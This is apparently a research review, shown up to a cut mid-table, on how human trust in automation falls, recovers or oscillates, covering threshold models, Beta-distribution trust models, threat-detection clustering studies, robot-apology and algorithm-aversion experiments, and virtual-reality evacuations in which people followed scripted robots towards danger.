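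Trust keeps oscillating because evidence pushes it below the lower threshold while the automation is in use, and forgetting raises it above the upper threshold while the automation is idle. The operator returns to the automation without new information about it, because the old, favourable belief comes back.

A cycle occurs only if both forces reach their threshold. The operator leaves automatic control only if the automation is worse than manual control by more than θ, and returns only if the initial belief exceeds manual capability by more than θ. For a manual capability of 0.6 and an operator who starts on automatic control, the possibilities are as follows.

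| Automation's capability | Initial belief | Result without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 or more | anything from 0.33 up | stays on automatic |
| below 0.33 | 0.87 or less | leaves once and never returns |
| below 0.33 | above 0.87 | leaves and returns repeatedly |

The top row includes a good deal of overreliance. If the automation's capability is 0.4, the operator would do better by hand, but P settles at −0.2 and never reaches the threshold. The middle row shows operators locked into manual control. The model can also be bistable. With an automation capability of 0.5 and an initial belief of 0.8, identical operators stay in whichever mode they start in. Lee and See wanted to explain this kind of divergence between similar people.

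Average capability over the twelve steps is 0.475 with cycling, compared with 0.6 for an operator who never uses the automation again. Locking into manual control would therefore be an improvement, although lock-in usually sounds like the worse outcome. The operator overrelies on the automation during the five automatic steps and chooses sensibly during the seven manual ones. Underreliance can't occur in this model because each mode's capability is a single number, and the number for manual control is always higher.

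The equations have the same form for automatic and manual control, so people can also switch back and forth because they misjudge their own skill. An operator who overrates their manual control, and can judge it only by taking over, would intervene, do badly, hand control back, and after a while feel ready to try again. The periods of manual control would then be underreliance. For one cycle to include both overreliance and underreliance, tasks would have to vary in difficulty, so that an operator who stopped using the automation after it failed on hard tasks would also lose its help with easy ones.

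### How far to believe the cycle

The example depends on forgetting, because if belief in an idle system stayed where it was, as it does when b0 is very large, the operator would leave once and never return. Gao and Lee's data provide very little evidence about b0. Setting it to 50, rather than 1 or ten billion, improved the fit by 5% in one of the four conditions and made no difference in the other three. That improvement concerns beliefs about manual control. Every trial began on automatic control, so operators always saw the automation, and Gao and Lee treated it as observable throughout. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether trust in an automated system recovers while the operator can't see it, as it does in the example.

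It may not do so smoothly. In the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, how far a result differed from a person's expectation predicted whether their reported belief changed at all. A person who has stopped using a system sees no results that could differ from their expectation. If belief changes only when people are surprised, disuse should end in lock-in. But people also forget, hear from colleagues, or see that a vendor has released a new version. A return prompted by real news about the system would not be the cycle in the example.

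Noise also affects the timing of switches. Gao and Lee's formula for the threshold, 1.9√(2σ²), gives 0.27 only if the noise in trust and self-confidence has a standard deviation σ of 0.1, although the paper lists 0.1 as the variance. With σ = 0.1 and s = 0.5, preference varies around its average with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The regular spells of five and seven steps then become irregular, and many switches come early, because trust spends several steps just short of each threshold.

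Noise also makes lock-in less permanent. An operator with an initial belief of 0.8 never returns in the noise-free version, but with noise P would exceed 0.27 about a third of the time once the bad impression had faded, so the operator would soon return. For an operator with an initial belief of 0.3, the threshold is 3.5 standard deviations away, and a return is very unlikely. Noise can even cause switching without a feedback loop. If both modes are equally good and the operator knows it, P is still above 0.27 in about one step out of twenty and below −0.27 just as often. A log of someone switching back and forth is therefore weak evidence for a self-sustained cycle, unless it also shows trust rising during disuse and falling during use.

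No such cycle appears in Gao and Lee's data, but its absence is not informative, partly because the automation was always observable. Gao and Lee also compared the model with the percentage of operators at each level of reliance in each trial, and those percentages could have stayed nearly flat even if individuals had cycled out of step with one another.

The model's good fit is also weak evidence, because Gao and Lee chose the parameters partly by rules and partly by searching for values that fitted well, and then measured the fit on the same data. They acknowledge that a good fit does not show how flexible a model is, and ask for tests on a wider range of tasks. They also doubt that one number can describe the capability of a complex system. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues are more optimistic about using the model elsewhere, because new observations can update it as a person works with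 the automation. Someone would still have to measure capability, which is much harder for an agent that writes software than for a pump with scheduled faults.

### Thresholds and hysteresis in later work

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a threshold model to individual people. Sixteen drivers travelled through a simulated city in a self-driving car whose automation they could switch on or off as they liked. The automation never made a mistake, but the drivers didn't know this. Construction zones made the driving look harder. In the model, a person uses the automation when trust is high enough, perceived risk is low enough or mental workload is high enough, and each driver has their own thresholds.

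For 13 of the 16 drivers, the model was right more than 80% of the time about whether the automation was on, and it reproduced all three ratings reasonably well for nine. Its 100% scores for two drivers are less impressive than they look, because no rating crossed a threshold and those drivers never switched. Jeevanandam and Jain then took seven drivers whom the model had described well, fitted it to the first half of each drive and predicted the second half. It was right more than 80% of the time for four of them, but only 41% and 36% of the time for two others. For one driver, it predicted all three takeovers in the second half from about five minutes of earlier driving.

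These drivers' trust fell and rose while the car's capability stayed the same, but the changes came from road conditions, as trust tended to drop in construction zones. The model cannot generate a cycle because it assumes that using the automation has no effect on trust, risk or workload. It also has one threshold for each rating, whereas Gao and Lee's model has two with a gap between them. Jeevanandam and Jain plan to relax the assumption that using the automation has no effect, which would be a useful test of whether explaining individual drivers' behaviour requires a closed loop.

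Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, model trust itself as having hysteresis. They adapt the curve that describes how iron stays magnetised after a magnetic field weakens, replacing the field with experiences that match or disappoint a person's expectations, and magnetisation with trust. Trust falls along one curve and recovers along another, less steep one. It moves between distrust and a level suited to what the system can do, and the longer it has stayed at either end, the more experience it takes to shift it. In this model, trust can never return to where it was before the person's first encounters with the system.

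Iron completes the magnetic curve, which physicists call a hysteresis cycle, only if something reverses the field. In this proposal, trust likewise completes a cycle only if a run of disappointments gives way to a run of good experiences. Unrein and colleagues have in mind people who must keep working with a system even when they distrust it, which gives trust a chance to recover. They do not say what would make the experiences alternate if the system stayed the same. They also do not fit equations or collect new data, relying instead on earlier findings, such as an experiment in which robot errors damaged trust more at the start of an interaction than after long use.

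Other researchers have proposed describing the decision to use automation as a phase transition, like water freezing when the temperature falls below a threshold. Properties of the automation, the operator and the surroundings act as the temperature, and a small change in one of them can tip a person from use to disuse. This fits the all-or-nothing behaviour in the juice plant. Its proponents also argue for models with fewer parameters than recent ones. But their case draws on a review of factors known to affect trust and reliance, and a sudden change at a threshold is not enough to establish hysteresis. To show it, an experimenter would have to slowly lower and then raise reliability with the same people, and find that they stopped and resumed using the automation at different levels.

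The little evidence on individual switching comes from tiny samples. *Dynamics of Trust in Automation and Interactive Decision Making* examined four people from a simulated driving study, the two best performers and the two worst. The worst performers stayed with the automation or with their own driving for long periods before switching, while the best used the automation briefly and consistently throughout. A wide gap between thresholds would produce such long periods, but so would drivers paying little attention to how well either mode was working.

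## Threat-detection experiments: people whose trust settles, swings or stays low

Finding a trust cycle takes a long series of ratings from each of many people. Experiments at the University of Michigan provide this, with 100 ratings per person. In one group, the "oscillators", trust rises and falls sharply although the machine's reliability stays the same. These swings look like the best candidate so far for a self-sustained cycle.

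### The surveillance task

The first of these data sets comes from *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017). *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) describes a later version of the task in detail. In each ten-second round, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair and also has to decide whether any of four drone photographs shows a person, who counts as a threat. The screen shows only one task at a time, and switching takes half a second.

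An automated detector announces "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each round. Participants can follow it and keep steering, or open the photographs and check for themselves. Steering earns up to 10 points a round and detection up to 5, so checking can lose participants steering points. After each round, they learn whether there was a threat, whether the detector was right and how many points they scored. They then mark their trust in the detector on a line.

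The detector's mistakes came in a random order that participants could not influence, and participants heard about every mistake, whether or not they had checked. Their trust therefore did not affect what they learned about the detector's accuracy, which corresponds to k = 0 in the earlier worked example.

### How far one piece of advice moves trust

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, from the same research group, used a memory task to measure how much trust changes from one round to the next. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 rounds, picked which of two pictures they had seen before. They chose once by themselves, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and chose again. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

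| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | +1.9 |
| wrong | right | wrong | +1.6 |
| right | right | right | +1.2 |
| right | wrong | right | −3.7 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | −4.2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust roughly three times as much as right advice raised it, so trust in an aid that was right three times out of four would stay about level. Wrong advice also lowered trust more when it led people into a mistake. When people had first picked the right picture, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the wrong advice and by 3.7 if they ignored it.

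This difference creates slight negative feedback, because a trusting person is more likely to follow bad advice and then lose more trust. But the effect is far too weak to keep trust swinging, since the difference is only 1.3 points on a 100-point scale and appears only in rounds where the aid is wrong and the person was right.

Researchers often call the greater effect of failures a negativity bias. Some of this effect would appear even in an unbiased person, because people expect a fairly good aid to be right. Suppose a person puts the aid's chance of being right at 75%. A success is then 25 points better than expected and a failure 75 points worse. If the person's trust always moves the same fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, a failure will move it three times as far as a success. Trust at the end of the memory task averaged 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability,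 so expectations could explain much of the observed difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people give failures more weight than they should.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, based only on the AI's stated confidence. Their model multiplies the size of each surprise by a learning rate, which can differ between successes and failures. When the AI was overconfident, the learning rate for people's baseline trust was higher for failures than for successes (0.46 against 0.29). In another of the four conditions, it was higher for successes (0.51 against 0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from whichever errors in their expectations are most informative. So although people commonly give failures more weight when learning about machines, they don't always do so.

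### Trust as two running counts

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two positive numbers, α, a running count of good experiences, and β, a running count of bad ones. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, α/(α + β). Each success adds a weight wₛ to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. The starting counts represent the person's prior view of automation. Both starting counts and both weights can differ from person to person.

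For example, if the starting counts are 6 and 4, trust begins at 6/10, or 0.60. With a success weight of 1, ten successes bring the counts to 16 and 4 and raise trust to 0.80. With a failure weight of 2, one failure then raises β to 6, and trust drops to 16/22, or 0.73. If the same failure comes after 100 successes instead, the counts go from 106 and 4 to 106 and 6, and trust drops only from 0.96 to 0.95.

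Trust in this model always settles if the system's reliability stays constant. After n rounds with a detector that is right a fraction r of the time, α has grown by about n r wₛ and β by about n (1 − r) w_f. The starting counts eventually stop mattering, and trust approaches

r wₛ / [r wₛ + (1 − r) w_f].

With the weights above and a detector that is right 80% of the time, trust settles at 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. This is lower than the detector's success rate because each failure counts double. The total count keeps growing while each new result adds only 1 or 2, so the changes in trust shrink towards zero. Guo and Yang built the model this way because earlier experiments had found that average trust stabilises with experience.

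The model also implies that experienced users are slow to notice a breakdown. After ten typical rounds with this detector, the counts are 14 and 8, and three failures in a row bring trust down to 0.5. After 100 rounds, the counts are 86 and 44, and reaching 0.5 takes 21 failures in a row. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) adds an ageing factor for past experience. If old experience fades at a constant rate, the total count levels off and each new result keeps moving trust noticeably. Trust then never settles completely, but it moves in response to successes and failures and does not oscillate on its own.

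Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people from the 2017 experiment, whose drones were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical prediction error (root mean square error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose to 0.085 when the model received only every 25th rating. A version of Lee and Moray's equation had an error of 0.101 and another existing model had an error of 0.139, both limited to the same information about the drones. Most people's ratings did vary at first and then level off, as the model assumes.

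### Three groups of people

The model predicted poorly for some participants, and four others reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang therefore sorted people by k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to the centre of its group. They clustered people by the average logarithm of their trust ratings, which distinguishes those who stay near zero, and by the model's prediction error for each person. They called the groups Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators.

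Bhat, Lyons and colleagues found the same three groups among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses with a drone's advice (*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, 2022). At each house, participants could send in an armoured robot, which took about ten seconds, or go in directly and risk injury. The drone's advice depended partly on its estimate of their trust.

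Chung and Yang repeated the clustering with 130 people and detectors that were right only 62% to 70% of the time. The typical trust values in this table are averages of logarithms, converted back to the original scale.

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Typical trust (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Model's prediction error | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
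| Rounds followed without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Rounds checked | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Total score (out of 1,500) | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

The shares of the three groups did not differ significantly between reliability levels. In the 2020 data, most people gave failures more weight than successes, but here the Bayesian decision makers gave successes slightly more weight on average (2.21 against 1.88).

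The disbelievers resemble people locked into disuse, but a lack of evidence can't be the reason, since they heard the detector's result after every round. They kept checking, which lost them steering points, and they detected threats no better overall. Judging by total score, they appear to have relied on the detector too little.

Chung and Yang also gave participants questionnaires on 28 personal characteristics before the task, and seven of these differed between the groups. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood and on "masculinity", which here means belief in distinct roles for men and women. They were also more extraverted than disbelievers and tended to score higher on intellect, which covers imagination and breadth of interests. Disbelievers expected less benefit from automation and were less inclined to expect machines to be nearly perfect. They also had the highest average neuroticism,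 though their difference from the Bayesian decision makers was not quite statistically significant.

With 28 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two differences at the usual 5% level, so seven is more than expected. But none of the seven would pass a strict correction, which would require a p-value below 0.002; the smallest was 0.008. The most credible results also appeared in the house-search experiment, where disbelievers again had low expectations and were less extraverted than oscillators. Oscillators in that experiment were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers, though frustration could just as easily be a result of unsteady trust as a cause.

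A decision tree based on the seven characteristics predicted people's groups with 70% accuracy, which is no better than labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker, since 91 of the 130 participants were in that group. The tree was better at finding people in the smaller groups, recognising 88% of disbelievers and all of the oscillators, but its overall accuracy means that it misplaced many Bayesian decision makers. Chung and Yang also set aside only a fifth of the participants for testing, which would normally include about three oscillators.

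### What makes someone an oscillator

These studies classify people as oscillators when the model predicts their trust ratings badly. Because the model always predicts that trust will settle, this group would include people whose trust cycles regularly. It would also include people who mark the rating line carelessly, react strongly to the latest result, or change their minds halfway through about what the scale means.

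Strong reactions alone could produce errors of the observed size. Suppose someone moves their trust 40% of the way towards 1 after every success and 40% of the way towards 0 after every failure. This is the earlier worked example with g = 0.4 and k = 0. If the detector is right 66% of the time, in random order, the standard deviation of this person's trust is

√(0.66 × 0.34 × 0.4/1.6) ≈ 0.24,

almost exactly the model's average error for oscillators. The chart of such a person's ratings would look dramatic, with steep falls and quick recoveries, but the ups and downs would come entirely from the random order of the detector's results.

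Different kinds of mistake could have a similar effect. In the 62% condition, only 8 of the detector's 44 alarms were correct, but 54 of its 56 "Clear" messages were. A participant might trust the detector after "Clear" and distrust it after "Danger", so their single trust rating would jump between the two. The model treats all successes alike and all failures alike, which Chung and Yang list as a limitation. The gap in accuracy between the two messages can't fully explain the oscillation, though, because at 70% reliability the gap was much smaller (67% for alarms and 75% for "Clear") and the share of oscillators did not differ significantly.

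In the fitted model, oscillators are mainly people with scattered ratings. Their starting counts average 3.8 and 3.5 and their failure weight 0.07, so one failure lowers predicted trust by about half a point out of 100. For Bayesian decision makers, with starting counts of 232 and 128 and a failure weight of 1.88, one failure lowers it by about a third of a point. The groups differ far more in the predicted spread of ratings, which has a standard deviation of about 17 points for the average oscillator and 3 points for the average Bayesian decision maker. For both groups, the model predicts ratings that vary around a nearly constant level. However, these figures are calculated from group averages, and the model cannot represent someone who reacts strongly to every result for 100 rounds, so some oscillators may have reacted that way.

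None of the three papers that use the label tested for a regular period. A test could remove the part of each person's ratings that the detector's successes and failures explain, then check whether the rest rises and falls at a steady interval more than random variation would. With 100 ratings per person, this could reveal a cycle of, say, 10 or 20 rounds. The feedback loops in this report's earlier sections couldn't explain such a cycle, because trust had no effect on the detector's visible record in the threat-detection task. It might instead come from attention or fatigue, for example.

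The oscillators' behaviour gives little sign of a cycle either. They followed the detector without checking in 40% of rounds, about as often as Bayesian decision makers did, and scored just as well. But these figures cover the whole session, so they can't show whether a person checked less when their trust was high, and the published analysis does not follow checking from round to round.

### Other ways of dividing people

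The groups a study finds depend on what it measures. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), a driving study, sorted people into a confident group and a skeptical one. According to Chung and Yang, the confident drivers started with more trust, lost it more slowly and regained more of it. The study did not identify a group whose trust oscillated, although some drivers' ratings may well have been erratic.

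*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing for a natural rhythm in trust. Fifty-one people supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. They chose how widely the robots spread out; a wider formation searched faster but detected survivors less reliably. Whenever their trust changed, they reported it in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds went by without a report.

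The model makes the next trust value depend on the present one and on whether the swarm has recently been finding survivors faster or slower than usual. It is a switched linear model, meaning that it uses one linear equation when performance is below expectation and another when it is above. Trust can therefore fall at one speed and rise at another. Clustering people by how strongly trust persisted in each case gave three groups:

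- ambivalent (59.2%), whose trust persisted about equally in both cases
- pessimistic (32.6%), quick to lose trust and slow to gain it
- optimistic (8.2%), quick to gain trust and slow to lose it

These percentages fit 29, 16 and 4 people, a total of 49 rather than 51. The labels also warrant some caution, because in the fitted equations for the pessimistic group, better performance slightly lowers trust. This suggests that the model missed much of what changed these people's trust.

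Williams and colleagues also fitted a version with two past values of trust. As in the worked example, such an equation has two multipliers, and it produces a gradual swing when they form a complex pair, which requires them to be the same size. Here, one was below 0.10 and the other between 0.9 and 1.0, so trust had no natural swing. This is the most direct evidence against an inbuilt rhythm in any of these studies, but the fitting procedure ruled out unstable equations from the start, and a trust record that stays flat between reports pushes the larger multiplier towards 1. The test also covers only how trust responds to performance. People's choice of formation affected how many survivors the swarm found, so a cycle could in principle have run through those choices, and Williams and colleagues did not analyse the whole loop.

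Biswas and colleagues draw a different distinction, between beliefs that change slowly and beliefs that do not visibly change. They compared several models on 656 short series of ratings, each from one person on one task. A model in which the rating never changes fitted best most often, in 35.5% of the series, followed by a model with different learning rates for good and bad news, at 26.1%. The no-change model was the best fit for 42 of the 240 participants in all three tasks and for another 73 in one or two, so it describes some people's responses to particular tasks better than a type of person. Each series also has only ten ratings, which is too few to classify it confidently. When Biswas and colleagues simulated people who never update, their procedure identified only 60% of them correctly.

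Some people went through all 30 trials without changing any rating within a task. Their average error in judging the AI's accuracy stayed at 0.295, while everyone else's fell from 0.305 to 0.211. Slow updating would eventually have corrected the error, but if a person truly never updates, the gain of the loop is zero.

The Michigan clustering cannot separate these two kinds of people. If someone marked 0.6 after each of the 100 rounds, the Beta model would fit their ratings closely, since large starting counts produce an almost flat line. The small error would place them among the Bayesian decision makers, so the size of that group is weak evidence of how many people learn from the detector's results.

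The experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed had only the first half of a trust loop. Its original analysis, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), found that people who believed more strongly in the AI's accuracy were more likely to delegate decisions to it. But delegating did not change what participants saw of the AI.

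## After a robot or adviser errs: falls, partial recovery and continued following

A trust cycle needs failures that make people rely on a system less, followed by a recovery that overshoots. Experiments in which a robot or an AI adviser makes an obvious mistake are a good way to look for both. Their results vary widely, with some people no longer relying on a machine they have seen fail, some still following it, even towards a fire, and others trusting it again within minutes.

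### Algorithm aversion

The claim that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err comes mainly from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants could earn money from accurate forecasts, such as predictions of how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts, some watched a person, some watched both, and some watched neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

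This is underreliance, since the algorithm was the better forecaster. But the experiments measured only a choice made soon after people saw the errors, so they don't show whether people would later have gone back to using the algorithm.

Later work narrowed the claim. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Their participants generally did not see the algorithm's mistakes, so the finding conflicts less with algorithm aversion than its title suggests. Aversion therefore looks more like a reaction to visible errors than a general dislike of algorithms, and that reaction could fade. Testing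 whether it does requires measuring trust several times.

### A construction robot that apologises

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) measured the trust of 30 Virginia Tech students who worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks. In the delivery task, students built a small wall of foam bricks and ordered the missing bricks from the robot, which fetched them. In the information task, they sent the robot to count the bricks left in storage and used its answer in a short exercise.

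In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. The researchers then had it fail, after which it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each event and again after a pause for reflection.

| Moment | Mean trust, delivery | Mean trust, information |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the robot | 65.3 | – |
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
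| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the delivery task, trust regained 8.6 of the 19.5 points it had lost, or 44%. In the information task, it regained 38%. Trust did not rise above its level before the failure in either task. After the failed delivery, trust returned to about its level before the students had seen the robot do anything, well below its level after the success.

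It is hard to say how much of this recovery was due to the apology, because every participant received one. People's annoyance may fade within minutes anyway, or they may be reluctant to give a low rating to a robot that has just apologized. The individual questionnaire items also suggest that the apology mostly repaired people's impressions of the robot's warmth and communication, rather than their confidence in its work. The rating for whether the robot met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41 after the failed delivery. After the apology, ratings of warmth and communication rose to the high 70s, above their starting point. Ratings of competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s, so if trust means expecting the robot to do its job well, much of the damage remained.

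The five students with the most negative attitudes to robots trusted the robot even less after the first apology. Several pessimistic participants said that on a noisy building site with deadlines, they would value immediate action more than an apology. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but their complaint is reasonable, because an apology gives no new evidence that the robot can do the task.

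After each task, the researchers also asked students whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. Of the 30 students, 27 (90%) said yes after one failure and 19 (63%) did after two, although average trust differed by only about four points between those two moments. Many students may have been just above a trust threshold, like the one in Gao and Lee's model, after the first failure and below it after the second. Or they may have counted failures, as those who refused often complained of "two errors in two simple tasks". Either way, a small change in average trust can accompany a large change in willingness to rely on a robot. That willingness is not quite the same as reliance, since the published averages cover all 30 students in both tasks, so saying no apparently did not stop anyone from continuing.

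In these averages, trust rose, fell and partly recovered twice, and each change followed an event the researchers had scripted. The swings were therefore forced, although on a chart they look like nearly two turns of a cycle.

### Automation that improves without anyone noticing

People may not notice when automation improves, because the change can come without a signal such as an apology. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in a series of images with the help of an automated recommendation. Over 300 trials, the reliability of the recommendations rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%.

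Trust started high and then fell in the group whose automation became less reliable. It also fell in the group whose automation improved from 50% reliability. According to Dalhousie University, where the researchers work, this group's trust kept falling even once the automation was always right. Among people whose automation improved, only those who started with a 70% reliable system came to trust it more.

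The Dalhousie researchers suspect that people who began with poor automation soon stopped paying attention to it. Nobody told participants whether a recommendation had been correct, so anyone who stopped checking could not know that the automation had improved. Ignoring it was sensible at first, because with only two colours to choose from, a recommendation that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. It became underreliance as the recommendations improved and people went on distrusting them.

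Even someone who kept checking would have had trouble seeing the improvement. Suppose a person identifies the colour correctly with probability p, the automation does so with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. With two colours, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

A person who is right 60% of the time will agree with a coin toss on half the trials and with perfect automation on 60%, so a 50-percentage-point improvement in the automation's accuracy looks like a 10-point improvement. For a person who is right 90% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 90%. If more confident people were also more accurate, this may help explain why Rittenberg and colleagues found that reliability influenced trust more when people's self-confidence increased.

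The calculation can't explain why trust fell, because agreement should still have risen a little. Comparing the two improving systems is more informative. Both eventually passed through the range from 70% to 100% reliability, yet people whose system had started at 50% continued to lose trust, while people whose system had started at 70% gained it. Their earlier experience affected how they judged similar performance later. This resembles hysteresis, though the two experiments used different people and neither lowered and then raised reliability for the same person.

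In the Dalhousie experiments, distrust could reduce the evidence a person took in, unlike in the Michigan threat-detection task, where people learned the result of every round whatever they did. Distrust could therefore sustain itself, leading to lock-in rather than oscillation. Trust levels persisted, and people noticed deterioration more readily than improvement.

It is unclear how general this result is. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* also compared increasing with decreasing reliability, and found that trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.82) or change significantly over time (p = 0.29). This is further evidence that trust can fail to follow reliability, but it does not reproduce the fall in trust.

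If missing information causes the problem, telling people the right answer should help. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes a version of the colour task that gives the right answer after every trial, which was expected to make trust rise and fall with reliability. The images in that version are 51% one colour and 49% the other, so people can hardly judge the automation by eye. Feedback may still not remove the asymmetry completely. In the choice experiment described earlier, people adapted less well to improvement than to decline even when they saw every result.

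### Advice over weeks and years

Distrust does not always last. Kahr's doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), studied people who received AI advice repeatedly. In two experiments, people made a series of legal decisions with advice that varied in accuracy and type of explanation. A third placed the AI's errors either early or late in a legal task. In a fourth, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed. The study also varied how uncertain the task was and how the researchers described the AI. Kahr then interviewed logistics professionals who had worked with an AI planning tool for several years.

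Trust and reliance were related in these studies but changed in different ways over time. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a while after its performance had changed. As people became more familiar with a system, they became more tolerant of its errors, and trust could recover. Kahr adds that this recovery may not always be appropriate.

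A more tolerant person loses less trust after a failure. This lowers the feedback loop's gain, which would make trust less likely to oscillate when feedback is delayed. But a tolerant person, like an experienced user in Guo and Yang's model, may be slow to notice when the system gets worse, so tolerance could also contribute to a slow drift into overreliance.

A more favourable explanation is that planners who use a tool for years may learn which of its errors matter and how to correct them, much as the students in the milk-plant experiment came to trust a pump with a constant error. They would then be judging the tool better, even if they have stopped complaining about it. The interviews may also make long-term trust look more resilient than it is, because planners who gave up on the tool early would not have had years of experience to describe.

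Kahr's results are consistent with trust falling and then recovering, with first impressions persisting for a time, but they don't show a repeated cycle. They also limit what algorithm aversion can explain, because people who see an AI err may accept its advice again if they keep working with it.

### Following a robot towards danger

People may also follow a machine straight after seeing it fail. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports that nearly three in five participants did so in a virtual-reality experiment led by the University of California, Merced, and published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. About 300 students experienced either a simulated fire or a simulated shooting, according to 홍's report for a Korean news site, *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (2026). Devices worn around the neck gave off the smell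 of smoke, a heater blew warm air, and students in the shooting heard screams and breaking glass.

Before the emergency, the robot took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. When it then asked the students to follow it, 59% walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the fire or gunfire (69% with a humanoid robot and 49% with a less human-looking one). When the robot switched itself off instead, every student escaped or hid. The students could evidently find safety by themselves, so following the robot was overreliance.

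*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method in more detail. Participants first toured a peaceful building, where the robot encouraged them to wander off and explore and told them they could leave by any visible exit. This was meant to stop them from assuming that the simulation required them to follow the robot. The shooting began in a second building, after the two wrong turns. The robot then gave a series of bad instructions, ending with an attempt to lead participants towards a distant exit near the shooter and away from closer exits that other characters had used.

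*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compared how people behaved in a virtual reality headset and in a real building when a fire alarm sounded and a robot led them away from nearby exits. Exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were similar in both settings. This supports using virtual reality to study evacuations, although the result may not extend to simulated shootings, which are much more frightening than a fire alarm.

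The Merced result is similar to an earlier one from an experiment in a physical building. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (2016) reported that people followed a robot's directions in a mock emergency even when its earlier behaviour should have made them wary. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thought people believed such robots knew more than they really did and never made mistakes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possible reasons, including that participants knew they were safe or were being polite.

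In one variation, the robot directed six people into a dark room whose doorway was partly blocked by a couch. According to Gizmodo Australia, two squeezed past the couch, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again. Because they said this after the emergency, it is not evidence that people followed a robot they already distrusted, but it does show why later reports of trust are a poor guide to what people did under pressure.

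In the Merced experiment, as Holbrook and colleagues describe it, the robot makes its two navigation errors in every condition. Without a comparison group whose robot guided them perfectly, one can't tell whether the errors reduced following from, say, 80% to 59% or had no effect. The 59% figure shows only that most people still followed the robot after its errors.

The robot's appearance seems to affect both how often people follow it after an error and how much trust they lose. People followed the humanoid more often after it had failed. But George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that in a study of conversations with a humanoid robot, people had more trust to lose in the more engaging version. A friendly manner may make people rely on a robot more in an emergency, but also make them more disappointed by an error when they have time to think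 about it.

The evacuation studies therefore show continued reliance on the robot rather than a recovery of trust, because participants faced only one emergency and had no later chance to trust it again.

### Why one or two failures cannot reveal a cycle

In the worked example from the first section, suppose trust is at its resting level for one step, and then a failure lowers it by one unit. With the same updating speed (g = 0.5) and a one-step delay, the table shows how far trust is from its resting level at each later step for three values of k, which is how strongly trust affects what people see.

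| Steps after the failure | k = 0, trust settles | k = 1, swings die away | k = 2, swings continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
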